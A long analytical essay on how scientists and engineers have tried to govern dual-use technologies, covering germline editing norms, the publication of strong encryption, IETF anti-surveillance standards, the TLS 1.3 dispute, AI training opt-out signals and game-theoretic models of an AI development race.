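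The norm has still had some effect. It probably discourages researchers who depend on universities, journals and grants, and it helps explain why even the start-ups promise to prove safety first. It also made He Jiankui's experiment a scandal, after which governments tightened their laws. In July 2026 Japan made implanting an edited embryo a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, but still allowed basic research, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). But the norm did not stop the one scientist known to have defied it, even though dozens of people knew or suspected what he was doing.

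The pioneers' limit has mostly held, but law probably accounts for more of the restraint than their statements do, at least among companies. Some of that law would be easy to undo. NPR (2025) reported that some observers thought the Trump administration's support for deregulation and IVF might lead to a change in the American rules. Congress could lift the restriction by leaving it out of the next spending bill, without passing a law that permits edited babies, and companies could then ask the Food and Drug Administration for permission to begin trials.

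## What did cryptographers gain by publishing strong encryption?

Academic cryptographers, who design methods for keeping messages secret, wanted almost everyone to use their tools, whereas the CRISPR pioneers gave theirs away and then tried to prevent one use of it. The cryptographers worried less about what people would do with strong encryption than about what governments and companies could do to people who lacked it. Many of them saw spreading the technology as a way to govern it, since no government can take back a method that thousands of people already know.

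Until the 1970s, as Vermeer recounts, encryption in the United States was almost entirely a government activity. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted foreign messages and protected American ones. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, expected that companies and ordinary people would soon need encryption too, because computers were starting to carry their records and conversations. In a 1977 memo quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), he warned of "inadvertent police state type surveillance through computerization".

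### How public-key encryption works

With older methods, two people needed to share a secret key before they could exchange encrypted messages, and Diffie and Hellman noted that one had to send the key to the other by courier or registered mail. Their 1976 paper, *New Directions in Cryptography*, proposed giving each person a public key for encrypting and a private key for decrypting. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a practical way to do this, now called RSA. Suppose Anna multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes the result, 33, along with the number 3. To send her the number 4, Ben raises it to the power of 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Anna raises 31 to the power of her private number, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. She can work out the 7 only because she knows which primes make 33. Anyone can find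 the factors of 33, but real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to factor their product.

### The letter of 1977

The IEEE, an engineering society, had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference where his group would present more. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to warn the society that publishing such work might break arms export laws, which covered encryption. He gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the agency's director denied trying to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

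Hellman had already asked the NSA which subjects he should avoid, and its staff would not tell him. He now consulted Stanford's lawyer, who thought that publication was legal but warned that if a court disagreed, Hellman himself could go to jail. Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, wanted to present their work anyway. After talking to their families, they let Hellman, whose job gave him more protection, speak for them. They stood on the stage with him during the talk, and the government took no action.

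By then there was little left to keep secret. Diffie and Hellman's paper had been out for almost a year, and 7,000 people had written to MIT for a report on RSA. The cryptographers won this contest mainly because they could not take back what they had already released. The First Amendment also helped, since a prosecution for giving a talk would probably have failed in court.

Publishing public-key encryption gave researchers more influence than inventing it. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out the main ideas by 1974, but the agency kept the work secret until 1997, so the inventors had no influence over how the public used encryption. Their work also suggests that someone else would soon have published the idea if Diffie and Hellman had not.

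### Inman's voluntary review

Vice Admiral Bobby Inman became director of the NSA on the day Meyer wrote the letter. Inman thought only governments and drug dealers bought encryption, so he went to California to ask academics why they cared about it. They told him businesses would soon need it to protect their computers. Inman still feared that foreign governments would start using codes the NSA could not break.

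He first sought a law restricting research, but the Carter administration and Congress both wanted to loosen the Pentagon's controls. The American Council on Education then set up a study group that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review. It recommended that authors send their papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and that they remain free to ignore the agency's objections. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, dissented because he thought a voluntary system could lead to a compulsory one. He had reason to be wary, because the patent office had once ordered him to keep his own encryption device secret, under threat of two years in prison, and had withdrawn the order only after public protests.

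By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found problems in two, which it resolved with the authors. The review system lasted about ten years. Inman recalled that it fell apart because uses for encryption had multiplied, so the cause was commercial. The system had worked while the field was a few dozen people who mostly knew one another, and it had required very little of them.

The NSA had more success influencing research grants and encryption standards. It reviewed grant applications, although it approved the one that led to RSA because, according to an internal history, the proposal was too general for the agency to "spot the threat". In the mid-1970s it had also persuaded IBM to shorten the key in the Data Encryption Standard, which banks and other businesses went on to use for decades. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the NSA wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two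 sides compromised on 56. Each bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so cutting eight bits made the cipher 256 times easier to break by trying them all. Diffie and Hellman campaigned publicly for a longer key and lost. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, showed that the key was too short by building a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in under three days.

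The experts were right in that dispute, but their expertise was not enough to win it. Although cryptographers were free to publish a better cipher, banks bought whatever the government had approved.

### Zimmermann's PGP

In 1991 the US Senate was considering a bill that called on makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could read messages when the law allowed it. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner in Colorado, hurried to finish a program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) before the bill could pass. It let anyone with a home computer use public-key encryption. In June he gave it to friends, who put it online for free, and it soon spread abroad.

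Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether Zimmermann had exported a weapon without a licence. In January 1996 prosecutors dropped the case without charging him or explaining why. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book. The export rules did not cover printed books, so people could legally send it abroad and scan the code back into a computer.

Zimmermann also had no licence for RSA, which was patented in the United States. The company that controlled the patent objected, but it could not recall free copies from people it could not identify. The patent clauses on CRISPR put pressure on companies that need investors and customers, but PGP had neither at first.

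Publishing strong encryption made it permanently available to people but did much less to determine whether they would use it. In 1999 Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar asked 12 people to sign and encrypt an email with a later version of PGP, and most failed to do so within 90 minutes.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration responded to strong encryption by proposing Clipper, a chip the NSA had designed for telephones and other devices. It encrypted calls with a secret cipher much stronger than the Data Encryption Standard, but two government agencies would each keep half of every chip's key. With legal authorisation, police could obtain both halves and listen in. Nobody had to buy the chip, but officials hoped that large government orders would make it the standard.

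Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested a prototype from the NSA. Each chip sent a block of data that police would need to recover the key, and the receiving chip confirmed that the block was genuine with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Blaze showed that a computer could generate random blocks until the chip accepted a false one, which took about forty minutes on average. People who did this could use the government's strong cipher without letting police recover the key.

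Blaze's discovery was front-page news. It embarrassed the NSA and made the chip harder to defend, but a longer checksum would have fixed the flaw. The plan was dead by 1996 mainly because hardly anyone outside the government wanted the chip. Foreign customers in particular had little reason to buy telephones whose keys the US government held.

### Bernstein's lawsuit and the export rules

While cryptographers won these disputes, export controls kept working. Companies needed permission to sell strong encryption abroad, and could usually export only products with keys of about 40 bits. Many did not want to make two versions, so they sold the weak one at home as well.

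Lawsuits over encryption put pressure on the government, but the courts never finally decided whether its export rules were constitutional. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he would need a licence as an arms exporter. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. An appeals court panel agreed in May 1999 by 2 votes to 1, but a larger group of judges then decided to rehear the case, which set the panel's decision aside. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003 after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. In 1996, another court had sided with the government against Philip Karn, an engineer who challenged a rule that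 let him export a book containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code.

President Clinton loosened the export controls in stages. In November 1996 he moved commercial encryption from the list of weapons to the Commerce Department's rules. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for police to recover keys. The government dropped that condition at the end of 1998. From January 2000, companies could sell consumer products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. Programmers could also post source code online if they notified the government.

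Commercial pressure probably did the most to bring about the change in 2000. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) had concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and Vermeer cites its evidence that American software companies were losing sales to foreign ones. By 1999, more than half of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to relax the rules, and researchers had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Cryptographers deserve some credit for that competition, because foreign companies could build on published methods.

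The change has lasted under four later presidents. But the export controls had delayed ordinary people's use of strong encryption for about two decades, and engineers had built weak options into widely used standards to comply with them. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using these weak options. Vermeer links the same practice to flaws found in 2023 in radios that emergency services use.

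### The weakened random-number standard

Encryption software uses random numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal standards, approved a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. It depended on two fixed points on a mathematical curve, and the NSA did not explain how it had chosen them. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the points could know a secret number that linked them. Anyone who knew that number could use about 32 bytes of the generator's output to predict everything it would produce next.

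Any specialist could check the argument, but NIST kept the standard for six more years. RSA Security, a company founded by RSA's inventors, made the generator the default in one of its products. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million for this, though the company denied knowing of any back door. NIST advised people to stop using the generator only in September 2013, after documents leaked by NSA contractor Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. By then someone else had altered the firewall software of Juniper, a network equipment maker, replacing one of the generator's points with their own, apparently to read customers' encrypted traffic. Juniper discovered the change in 2015.

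The response to Shumow and Ferguson's warning is the strongest evidence against relying on publication alone. The warning was public and correct, but it had almost no effect until a leak caused a scandal over the standard. The cryptographers could not withdraw the standard themselves because that power belonged to NIST.

### Surveillance that went around encryption

Snowden's documents also showed how much the NSA could learn without breaking strong encryption. It collected records of who telephoned whom, which encrypting a conversation does not hide. It obtained messages from Google, Microsoft and other companies through legal orders, because those companies could read most of what their users stored. It also worked with GCHQ to tap the private cables that Google and Yahoo each used to carry unencrypted data between their own data centres.

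Cryptography made online shopping and banking possible by protecting information on its way to a company's computers. The surveillance Hellman had feared in 1977 came about anyway, because people handed their messages to companies that governments could compel to disclose them. After 2013, the companies encrypted their internal cables, and engineers built more encryption into internet standards.

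In a 2015 essay, *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, blamed his own field for failing to deal with mass surveillance. "Cryptography rearranges power," he wrote, so cryptographers could not treat their work as politically neutral. He thought that most academics had turned to intellectually appealing puzzles, often with military funding, and had done little for ordinary people. Some popular ideas even favoured those in power. In identity-based encryption, for example, a person's email address can serve as the public key, but a central authority creates everyone's private keys and can therefore read everyone's messages. Rogaway urged his colleagues to choose problems according to whom the answers would help.

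Four months later WhatsApp finished adding end-to-end encryption, in which only the people in a conversation have the keys, for more than a billion users. This was the kind of protection Rogaway wanted, and it relied on methods descended from Diffie and Hellman's. But it doesn't refute his criticism of universities, because a small group of programmers who made the messaging app Signal did much of the work, and WhatsApp's managers decided to use it. WhatsApp's users did not have to understand keys or install anything unusual, so one company's decision did far more to spread encrypted messaging than 25 years of PGP.

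### The cost of a tool that nobody can recall

Cryptographers who release a program cannot choose who uses it. Since about 2013, criminals have used public-key encryption to lock the files of hospitals, companies and city governments and demand money for the private key. Public-key methods suit this crime well because attackers can leave the public key on the victim's computer without letting the victim unlock the files. Adam Young and Moti Yung described such an attack in 1996, when the methods had already been public for almost twenty years.

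Child protection groups stress a different harm. Companies find images of child abuse mainly by comparing what users send with databases of known images, which they can't do on their servers if the messages are end-to-end encrypted. The American clearing house for reports of online child exploitation received 36.2 million in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. It attributed the fall partly to a new way of grouping related reports and partly to the spread of end-to-end encryption. Nobody knows how much abuse has gone unreported because of encryption.

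Police can sometimes get around encryption as the NSA did. In 2020 French and Dutch police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted telephone service popular with drug traffickers, and the messages led to more than 6,500 arrests within three years. But such operations are expensive, and investigators can't repeat them for every suspect.

Publishing strong encryption did less harm than the NSA had feared in the 1970s, at least at first. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments took up the new methods much more slowly than he had predicted. After the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter, he regretted worrying more about protecting the NSA's ability to listen than about getting good encryption to American companies. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers broke into American telephone networks, US security officials advised people to use encrypted messaging.

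Hellman has also had second thoughts, mostly about how he made his decision. He recalled telling himself at the height of the dispute to forget what was right, because he would never have more impact on society. Years later, he watched a documentary in which Manhattan Project scientists explained why they had kept working on the bomb after Germany's defeat, and he recognised his own reasoning. He still thinks he would have done most of what he did. But he could not have reversed it if he had been wrong, and he vowed never to decide anything that way again.

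### Britain's order to Apple

Governments can no longer stop people from learning about strong encryption, so they now put pressure on the companies that supply it. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys to a user's online backups on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read the backups. Britain secretly issued Apple a technical capability notice, which ordered it to keep the ability to read such data. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature for British users.

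Apple also challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases. A judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) sets out what followed. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

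On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice, after the government had refused for almost two years to admit it. The tribunal has not yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that case in the first half of 2027, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). A government spokesperson argued that elected governments and judges should make decisions about public safety, and that these decisions should not be made "in the boardrooms of technology companies". That is a serious objection to governing a technology by spreading it, because voters did not approve the release of PGP or WhatsApp's change of policy. But British voters could not judge the order to Apple either while the government kept it secret.

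The published methods still work in Britain, and anyone there can encrypt a file before uploading it. But the order mattered because most people use whatever protection comes with their phone, so their encryption depends on a few large companies.

### The European proposals to scan messages

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that could have required companies to scan encrypted messages. Critics call it "Chat Control". Companies would have to check these messages on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption. A group of well-known cryptographers and security researchers had already argued in 2021 that such scanning amounts to mass interception spread across everyone's devices. In November 2025 the member states' governments dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages from their version of the law, according to a report quoted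 in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025).

A temporary regulation lets companies voluntarily scan unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028 (*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, 2026). Negotiators working on the permanent law had provisionally agreed to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the talks, reports that at least nine governments want companies to be free to search unencrypted messages for known abuse images, new ones, and adults grooming children. Spain's representative pointed to more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish groups had found on TikTok. The European Parliament wants searches limited to particular users and known material, with prior approval.

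Negotiators may remove the protection for encrypted messages. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, has proposed removing the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that companies could then scan messages on people's devices before encrypting them. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the governments' plans, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists signed an open letter opposing the plans. The negotiators had planned to finish on 8 December 2026, but at the start of that month they still disagreed about whom companies could scan and for what.

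## Can internet engineers limit surveillance through standards?

Engineers who write the specifications for phones and browsers can build in encryption that protects people who know nothing about it. Many of these specifications come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which the engineers behind several core internet technologies formed in the 1980s, according to APNIC's *RFC 8890* (2020). The IETF publishes them in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs).

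### How the IETF decides

The IETF has no formal membership. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and people take part as individuals even when an employer pays them to. Working groups settle technical questions by "rough consensus", as judged by their chairs, rather than by vote. At a meeting, the chairs may ask supporters of a proposal to hum, and then opponents, though they now often use online polls.

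A loud hum settles a question only if the group has also considered the serious objections. One technical flaw that nobody can fix can therefore defeat a proposal that most of the group supports. The group can still overrule a minority's objection once the others have understood it and decided that they can live with the problem. The chairs then confirm the result on the mailing list.

No law requires anyone to follow an RFC. Manufacturers follow RFCs because a browser and a web server from different companies can connect only if both use the same rules. The engineers' influence therefore comes mainly from setting the default, since anyone who wants something different has to build it and persuade others to use it.

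### Four policy statements

In August 1996, while the United States still restricted exports of strong encryption, the two bodies that oversee the internet's architecture and standards opposed export controls, limits on key length, and key escrow, in which a government or another third party holds copies of people's private keys (IAB and IESG, 1996). They argued that escrow would give attackers new targets, while criminals could encrypt their messages by another method first. Their statement became RFC 1984, a number chosen to refer to Orwell's novel. In 2015, with governments discussing escrow again, the steering group (the IESG) made it a Best Current Practice. IESG's *Document Action* explained that the statement's principles had "held up well".

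Wiretapping came up at the IETF in 1999, when engineers were moving telephone calls onto the internet. American law already required telephone companies to make their networks tappable. By the IETF's own account, participants in one of its working groups raised the issue, although Vermeer describes the IETF as refusing a request from the US government. Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list to discuss it, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington, where a sizeable part of the audience abstained in a show of hands.

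In *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (RFC 2804, 2000), the IAB and IESG said that the IETF would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. They argued that laws differ between countries, that extra complexity tends to create security flaws, and that a system that can secretly admit a third party cannot promise anyone privacy. They took no position on whether wiretapping was wrong, because participants disagreed and a protocol cannot detect whether its use is moral.

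The IETF's earlier policy defined wiretapping as aimed at particular people, so random monitoring of a large population did not count unless somebody then searched the results for a smaller group. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 showed surveillance on a scale that this policy had hardly addressed. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), published as RFC 7258, recorded the IETF's response. It defined an attack as behaviour that defeats the intentions of people who are communicating, without their agreement. The monitor's motive made no difference, because a spy agency, an advertiser and a criminal can all use the same technique, and a protocol cannot admit one and keep out the others. Designers would have to be able to explain how they had considered mass monitoring. The aim was to make such monitoring more expensive or easier to detect, since no protocol can hide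 everything.

In August 2020, Nottingham argued in RFC 8890, *The Internet is for End Users*, that the IETF should favour ordinary users when their interests conflict with those of companies, governments or network operators. He admitted that engineers have no special insight into what is good for users. He said they should consult users, which is hard because standards work is slow and obscure. RFC 8890 records the view of the architecture board (the IAB), whereas RFC 7258 records a consensus of the whole IETF.

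### The dispute over TLS 1.3

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. When engineers rewrote it after Snowden's leaks, they had to decide whether to put these principles into practice even though this would create problems for banks and network operators.

In older versions of TLS, the browser could choose a secret and send it to the server, encrypted with the server's long-term public key. Anyone who later obtained the matching private key could decrypt every such connection they had recorded, even from years earlier. In 2013 the US government demanded the private key of Lavabit, an email service that Snowden used. The key would have exposed the traffic of about 400,000 customers, and the owner shut the service down.

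TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in August 2018 after four years and 28 drafts, removed this method. For a new connection, both sides normally make temporary secrets. Suppose they publicly agree on the numbers 2 and 11:

1. The browser secretly picks 3. It raises 2 to the power of 3 and sends the result, 8.
2. The server secretly picks 6. It raises 2 to the power of 6, which gives 64, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 9.
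3. The browser raises 9 to the power of 3, and the server raises 8 to the power of 6. When each divides by 11, both get a remainder of 3, which they use to make their shared key.

An eavesdropper sees only the 8 and the 9. As with RSA, real systems use numbers too large for anyone to work out the rest. Both sides then discard their secret numbers, so someone who later steals the server's long-term key still can't decrypt old recordings. Engineers call this property forward secrecy. The IAB and IESG noted in 1996 that it generally conflicts with key escrow.

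Many banks relied on the old method. They copied traffic inside their data centres and decrypted it with their own servers' keys to find malware, investigate fraud and trace faults. In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy of BITS, a technology group for American financial companies, asked the working group to keep the method. He feared that regulators would eventually make banks adopt TLS 1.3. Kenny Paterson, a cryptographer, replied, "My view concerning your request: no", and explained that the group was trying to build a more secure internet.

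Other participants suggested that banks keep the previous version on internal networks, have their servers record the key for each connection, or decrypt traffic at intermediate machines. The banks answered that these options would be expensive or too slow in large data centres. In July 2017 several engineers proposed letting a server reuse its secret number, but participants at the Prague meeting were split and the proposal did not advance. A 2018 version would have worked only if the browser allowed it. Opponents said a government could then block every browser that did not, and the group again reached no consensus. The working group had already removed the old method and needed consensus to restore it, so the method stayed out.

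Network operators had related complaints. Some filtered websites by reading the certificate that a server sends to prove its identity, which TLS 1.3 encrypts. In 2018 the IETF published RFC 8404, a long account of how encryption affects operators, but it did not restore their ability to read the certificate. The IETF did make one concession to existing equipment. Many firewalls broke connections that looked unfamiliar, so the designers made the opening messages of TLS 1.3 resemble those of the previous version.

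The banks then turned to another standards body, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which published a variant called Enterprise TLS in October 2018. The server uses the same secret number for many connections and gives a copy to monitoring equipment. In the example above, a device that knows the server's 6 can combine it with the browser's 8 and work out the shared 3. An ordinary browser can connect without detecting this. ETSI provided for a notice in the server's certificate, but browsers do not check for it. The IETF objected to the name, and in 2019 ETSI changed it to Enterprise Transport Security.

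The working group could veto what went into TLS 1.3, but it couldn't control what a bank did with its own servers. Its decision has lasted eight years, though it changed the public web less than one might expect from the dispute, because earlier versions of TLS allowed temporary secrets and most browser connections already used them by 2018.

### Who encrypted the web

The IETF published its first version of TLS in 1999, yet most web page loads were still unencrypted sixteen years later. About 39 per cent were encrypted in late 2015, according to Firefox data published by Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues website certificates. The share reached 58 per cent in mid-2017 and 81 per cent in early 2020.

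One reason for the delay was that a site needs a certificate to offer encryption, and owners usually had to buy one and install it by hand. In December 2015, Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates that a server could obtain automatically. People from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan had helped to start it. By February 2020, it served 192 million websites.

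Browser makers pushed websites to encrypt. In 2015 the IETF finished HTTP/2, a faster way to load pages, but its engineers could not agree to make encryption compulsory. Google and Mozilla supported HTTP/2 in their browsers only over encrypted connections, so a site that wanted the extra speed had to encrypt. From July 2018, Google's Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure". A year later Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a certificate that would let the government read their encrypted traffic, and the main browser makers blocked the certificate.

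These changes overlapped, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. They all needed protocols from the IETF, but encryption spread quickly only after other organisations made it free and began to penalise sites without it. The IETF later contributed more through QUIC, a transport protocol it published in 2021, which has no unencrypted mode and now carries much of the web's traffic.

### Surveillance that standards do not reach

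Before the wiretapping debate, the steering group asked in *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept* (1999) whether refusing would leave the work to others, who might do it less securely. ETSI did write standards for lawful interception, and Cisco designed an interception system for its network equipment. Fred Baker, who had chaired the IETF when it adopted the policy, co-wrote the 2004 description of Cisco's system, and Baker (2005) recommended it to network engineers in *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged*. Publishing the description fit the policy's request that wiretapping methods be made public so that experts could look for flaws.

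The IETF had also warned in its policy that people would use wiretapping tools in ways their designers never intended. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the interception functions in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges to eavesdrop on more than 100 people, including the prime minister. The IETF's refusal kept such functions out of its protocols, but it could not keep them out of telephone networks.

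Governments can also block a protocol they dislike. Even with TLS 1.3, the website's name normally remains visible in the browser's first message. Engineers tested a way to encrypt the name, and in 2020 China began blocking connections that used it.

A larger limit is that companies can still read much of what users send them, as Snowden's documents showed. Nottingham acknowledged that data collection "inside otherwise secure connections" is a major problem. Encryption hides a search from the internet provider but not from Google, so it has shifted some knowledge about users from network operators to the large platforms.

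Those platforms employ many of the IETF's participants, as do equipment makers and network operators. Encrypting web traffic suited both users and Google, which lost nothing by it. A standard that restricted what the participants' own employers do would be a harder test of whether the IETF puts users first.

### Asking AI companies not to train on a website

The IETF has been trying something similar since January 2025, when it set up a working group on AI preferences. Website owners already use a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) reports that almost 21 per cent of the 1,000 most popular sites had rules for OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, in July 2025. But owners have to name each company's crawler separately, and new ones keep appearing. The working group wants to let owners state what others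 may do with their content, whoever collects it. A newspaper could then allow search engines to list its articles but refuse to let anyone train AI on them.

The group planned to finish in August 2025, then moved the date to August 2026 and missed it again. In a draft from August 2026, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, Keller and Thomson (2026) warned that the definitions still lacked consensus. Even training had been difficult to define. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that a poll of the room favoured covering all AI models, partly because a company might train a model for one purpose and later use it to generate text. By August, however, the draft covered only models used to generate content.

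The sharpest disagreement is over AI systems that look up web pages to answer a question. Publishers at the April meeting said these systems were replacing visits from search engines, and that garbled answers, such as "Frankenstein recipes", could damage their brands. Another participant objected that controlling how people use information after publication conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. The group has not settled on a category for this use.

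On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic adopted a narrower signal, proposed in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* by Kelley, who works for Anthropic. A site can add a few lines to robots.txt to refuse AI training by every company that honours them. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, but Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, points out that it may become the standard in practice because the largest AI and search companies have adopted it. She also notes that it has no equivalent setting for search, although Google and Microsoft together run almost the entire web search market.

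The working group had some effect, since the companies took their definition of training from its draft. But the companies decided which part of the group's two years of work to use and when to start. Microsoft will honour the signal from 1 February 2027 and Google intends to in early 2027, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*. Anthropic has started implementing it. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* gives only "the coming months" as its timeline and calls the effort voluntary.

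It is uncertain how well AI developers will follow the signal. Cui, Zha and colleagues (2025) note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all said their crawlers obey robots.txt. TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging AI companies, reported that the share of AI crawler visits that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3 per cent in late 2024 to about 13 per cent in mid-2025. TollBit profits from publishers' concern, and its figures include crawlers that fetch pages to answer questions as well as those that collect training data. Outsiders also find it much harder to check what a company trains on than which pages its crawlers visit.

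Unlike TLS, which works even when an eavesdropper refuses to cooperate, a preference signal depends on its recipients, and Keller and Thomson's draft lets them choose whether to follow it. Browser makers tried something similar from about 2010 with Do Not Track, a setting that asked websites not to track people across the web. Most advertising companies ignored it, and the group writing a standard for it closed in 2019. A later privacy signal has had more effect in California, where the law requires companies to respect it. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that included its failure to do so. AI companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commit to following machine-readable preferences, which may give the new signal some force that its engineers can't provide themselves.

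## Have safety-minded AI developers sped up the race?

When AI developers who fear their own technology train a stronger model, they may push rivals to train one too. How much they have sped up the race depends on how rivals respond and what those rivals would have done anyway. By contrast, the engineers who put encryption into internet standards did not hasten the surveillance they opposed.

### A model of racing teams

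*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a fixed maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster, however careful the other teams were.

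The higher µ is, the more skill decides the race and the less a team can gain by cutting corners. The other important number, enmity (e), measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so at maximum enmity (e = 1) a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

In the Nash equilibrium, each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, that level is µ divided by the product of e and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but it also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those cases are rarer when there are more rivals, so the team has less to lose by cutting safety.

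With µ at 2 and maximum enmity, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams generally make disaster more likely, and so does more information about the teams' capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the leading team can tell how many precautions it can take and still win. It can take every precaution if it is far ahead, but takes almost none if it is barely ahead. However, if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams lower the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

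Armstrong and colleagues found that less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. With five uninformed teams, halving enmity would reduce it from 60 to 20 per cent. They therefore recommended building trust and encouraging teams to merge. Anthropic's founders instead split from OpenAI, and Zarkesh's resignation letter describes how the company's need to lead gave it a reason to distrust its rivals.

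But the model cannot show whether founding Anthropic was a mistake. All its teams care equally about disaster, so none can represent a newcomer that is more careful than the rest. The model also leaves out when AI arrives, so it cannot show whether a team could make it arrive sooner.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race over time. Developers who skip safety work move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains, and developers copy whoever is doing well. If the prize is large and close, and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, developers are better off all being safe when the chance of a setback exceeds 33 per cent. But safe behaviour prevails only when that chance exceeds 78 per cent. Between those figures, skipping safety work spreads even though it leaves developers worse off, and regulation would help.

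In this model, developers gain from being reckless when the risk of disaster is below 33 per cent. That result doesn't apply to a disaster that kills bystanders, because the model mainly includes the developers' own gains and losses. When the prize is distant, safe developers tend to do better unless the risk is low.

### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) have since tested how people behave in such a race, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired people online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100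 units of the experiment's currency, while a single round paid at most 2.4.

Winners and players who tied could lose everything they had earned. Their chance of losing it was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A winner in the 60 per cent group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

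The analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices, but the results supported neither prediction.

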